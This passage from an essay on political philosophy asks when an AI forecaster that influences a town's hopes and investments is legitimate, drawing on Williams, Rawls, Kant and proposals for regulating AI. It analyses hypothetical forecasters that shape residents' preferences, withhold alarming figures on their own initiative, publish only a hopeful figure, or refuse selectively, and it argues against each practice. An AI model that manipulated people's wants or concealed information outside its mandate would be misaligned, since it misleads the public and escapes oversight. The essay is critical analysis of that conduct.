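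Other trust may come from the forecaster's own power. If ports that receive an 85% forecast succeed because of it, each success makes the next forecast more persuasive. Residents who have stopped wanting a smaller steelworks also have no complaint against a forecaster that gave it 2%. Suppose the developer now says that the residents' trust justifies letting the forecaster shape what they want. The reply runs as follows:

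1. A forecaster that has shaped people's wants may leave them content whether it has served them well or badly.
2. Contentment that would exist in either case is no evidence of which one is true.
3. So trust that rests on this contentment cannot justify the power that produced it.

Some invented figures make the second step clearer. If residents have a 90% chance of approving of the forecaster whether or not it has served them well, their approval is no evidence that it has. Now suppose an investigator shows people from a similar town that has never used a forecaster how life in the harbour town has changed, then asks whether they approve. If they have an 80% chance of approving when the forecaster has served the residents well and a 20% chance when it has not, their approval raises the probability that it has from 50% to 80%.

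The usual objection is that the principle rules out too much. Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Every state runs schools that teach children to respect it, and few adults could separate their own reasons from their upbringing. Aytac adds that people may accept a state because its power over others has become part of their identity. The state has not dominated these people, yet Williams's principle would discount their acceptance.

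The word "solely" in the broader version partly resolves this, because residents' acceptance can count if they also have a reason for it that does not depend on the forecaster's influence. It is hard to find out whether they do. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams as relying on the counterfactual question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Researchers could try to answer the equivalent question about a forecaster by studying towns that do not use one, as long as such towns exist.

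### How publicity differs from acceptance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a related requirement, publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he thought that principles of justice should not work only because some people are ignorant of them. Everyone should be able to know the rules and know that others know them too. A forecaster that kept residents content by choosing which figures to show them would fail this test if the method worked only while they were unaware of it.

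Publicity concerns whether a power could survive exposure, while Williams's principle concerns where people's acceptance of it came from. A power can meet one requirement and fail the other. If a developer announced that its system encourages realistic hopes, and residents who had grown up with the system all approved, that would satisfy publicity, but their approval might be circular because the system may have produced it. If a developer quietly rounded figures to the nearest 5%, and residents would accept this if they heard about it, the secrecy would breach publicity even though the rounding had not produced their acceptance.

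Rawls hoped that a fully public system of justice would leave little room for false consciousness, but he conceded that publicity could not guarantee its absence. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for requiring publicity of moral theories fail, while *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the requirement. It is easier to justify for a forecaster hired by a town council than for moral theories in general, because residents cannot supervise a power whose rules they do not know.

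To satisfy both requirements, the town could let residents set the terms away from the forecaster's influence. An assembly chosen by lot would discuss what it wanted for the waterfront before seeing any forecast, and would hear from towns that do not use a forecaster. Any permission the assembly gave the forecaster would lapse after four years unless a new assembly renewed it. Nobody appears to have tried this with a forecaster. As the forecaster spread, it would also become harder to find people whose hopes it had not influenced.

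### Proposals for public oversight

Recent proposals for overseeing AI systems that shape opinion mostly concern chatbots, but they show which parts of the problem governments have noticed. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for language models' influence on their users' views, warns that this influence may favour one political side, be unconnected to the truth, or bypass people's ability to reason for themselves. An honest forecaster could avoid the first two problems and still lead people to want less than they otherwise would.

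In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy under which companies that steer their chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be deceiving consumers. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) objects that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. FDD (2026) complained in its comment to the commission that the proposal concentrates on deliberate manipulation and misrepresentation by AI companies and overlooks foreign governments' influence on the material AI systems learn from.

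The policy might catch a developer who secretly lowered a campus's chances for political reasons, but not one whose system discouraged people by accident. Williams did not discuss regulators of this kind, but his principle suggests a further problem. A government that can influence what AI systems tell citizens about it may help produce the approval it later cites in its own defence.

In *Regulating AI Persuasion*, Lin proposes applying existing campaign finance rules to persuasive chatbots. He cites his team's Canadian experiment, in which one in 11 voters who talked with an AI supporting Mark Carney switched their vote to him. Such rules suit a chatbot that campaigns for a candidate, but they fit an AI forecaster less well, because its forecasts may discourage a candidate's supporters even if it favours no one.

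Two other approaches depend less on officials' views of what is ideological. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring of AI systems' effects on politics, which would help citizens and lawmakers to follow those effects and influence them. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends a law that would require enough transparency for independent public oversight, regulate design features rather than content, and involve affected communities. The European Commission has also opened a consultation on new election guidelines for very large online platforms and search engines, with a focus on generative AI (The Brussels Times, *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity*, 2026).

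Monitoring is the most useful of these for a forecaster, because it could reveal changes that nobody intended. But the public gets a say only if somebody has to act on the findings. Ostbelgien's parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations twice within a year, and a town council could accept the same duty to debate its monitors' findings.

### A forecast kept secret to prevent a panic

Suppose the forecaster estimates a 20% chance that the harbour town's savings bank will run out of cash this month. If savers heard this, they would rush to withdraw their money and the chance would rise to 70%, so the forecaster says nothing.

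Immanuel Kant's 1795 test for such cases holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it is incompatible with publicity. The rule "Publish forecasts about the bank unless they are alarming" fails this test, because savers who knew the rule would be alarmed by silence. The council could pass the test by announcing that all forecasts about individual banks, good or bad, go only to the banking regulator for six months and then become public. Savers could then infer nothing from silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a police raid, whose date has to stay secret although the public can know and debate the policy behind it.

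Central banks have used delayed disclosure. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent two large British banks up to £61.6 billion and revealed the loans a year later. Officials with a legal mandate made that decision. A forecaster that hides a figure on its own initiative has no such mandate, and it keeps the danger from anyone who could help the bank. Secrecy is also unfair to people who deposit savings in the meantime, so it should come with deposit insurance.

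The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have allowed more secrecy. He argued that an action that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done in secret, and that this doctrine should stay fairly secret too. A forecaster that followed him would also conceal that it withholds information, so residents could not tell whether its silence meant good news or bad.

The argument for secrecy depends on savers making the danger worse by reacting to it. People who flee a flood do not make the water rise, so withholding a flood forecast would lead to deaths and prevent, at most, some traffic jams.

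### A hopeful forecast that is meant to come true

A forecaster that wants the town to prosper might publish the 85% forecast for the port and keep quiet about the 15%. The published figure would be true, but the forecaster would have made a choice that belonged to the town. It would also have led investors to mistake part of a plan for an ordinary estimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, in which courts secretly aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept their rulings more readily. Publicising this rule might defeat its purpose. But a more general rule, such as "one may pursue a legitimate goal by letting people think that one is pursuing another", could be public without defeating its purpose. Whether a rule passes Kant's test therefore depends on how generally it is worded.

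The philosopher David Luban suggests that failing the test, meaning that publicity would defeat the policy, is a sign of injustice only when people would have morally good grounds for the reaction that defeats it. Investors have such grounds here because their own money is at risk. If they learned that the forecaster exaggerates and discounted its 85% forecast to 45%, the port would fall below the tipping point and could drift towards 15%.

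The same 85% forecast could be legitimate if the town had chosen it openly. Everyone would know that 15% was also possible, that the council was aiming for 85%, and how many investors had pledged money. If the investors all expected each other to take part, the forecast could come true without deceiving anyone. Choosing openly could not make a 97% forecast legitimate, because the true chance would be only 90% even if everyone believed it.

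### A forecaster that refuses to answer

Refusing to forecast can be an exercise of power. If the town hall considers only proposals that come with a forecast, a forecaster that declines to assess the smaller steelworks removes it from the agenda. Refusing is still sometimes the most modest choice, because the question may lie far outside the system's record, or the answer may depend on a choice between self-fulfilling futures that nobody has authorised the forecaster to make.

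Refusals can also favour people who have other sources of advice. If every public forecaster declined to discuss the port, the shipping companies could still pay for private advice, but the school-leavers probably could not. Erikson makes a related argument about voting advice from chatbots, which nearly 5% of British voters sought before the local elections of May 2026. She wants regulators to reduce the risks but keep the advice accessible, because it can also help people to vote.

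A legitimate refusal would therefore follow a published rule that applied whether or not the answer was welcome, and the forecaster would give its reason. The council would have to treat the missing figure as unknown rather than low, and let the steelworkers submit a forecast from someone else. The forecaster should also avoid answering for the port and the campus while refusing for the smaller works, since councillors might take the missing forecast as a bad sign. If it cannot assess an option, it should say so beside the other figures, and the council should not rank the options by those figures alone.
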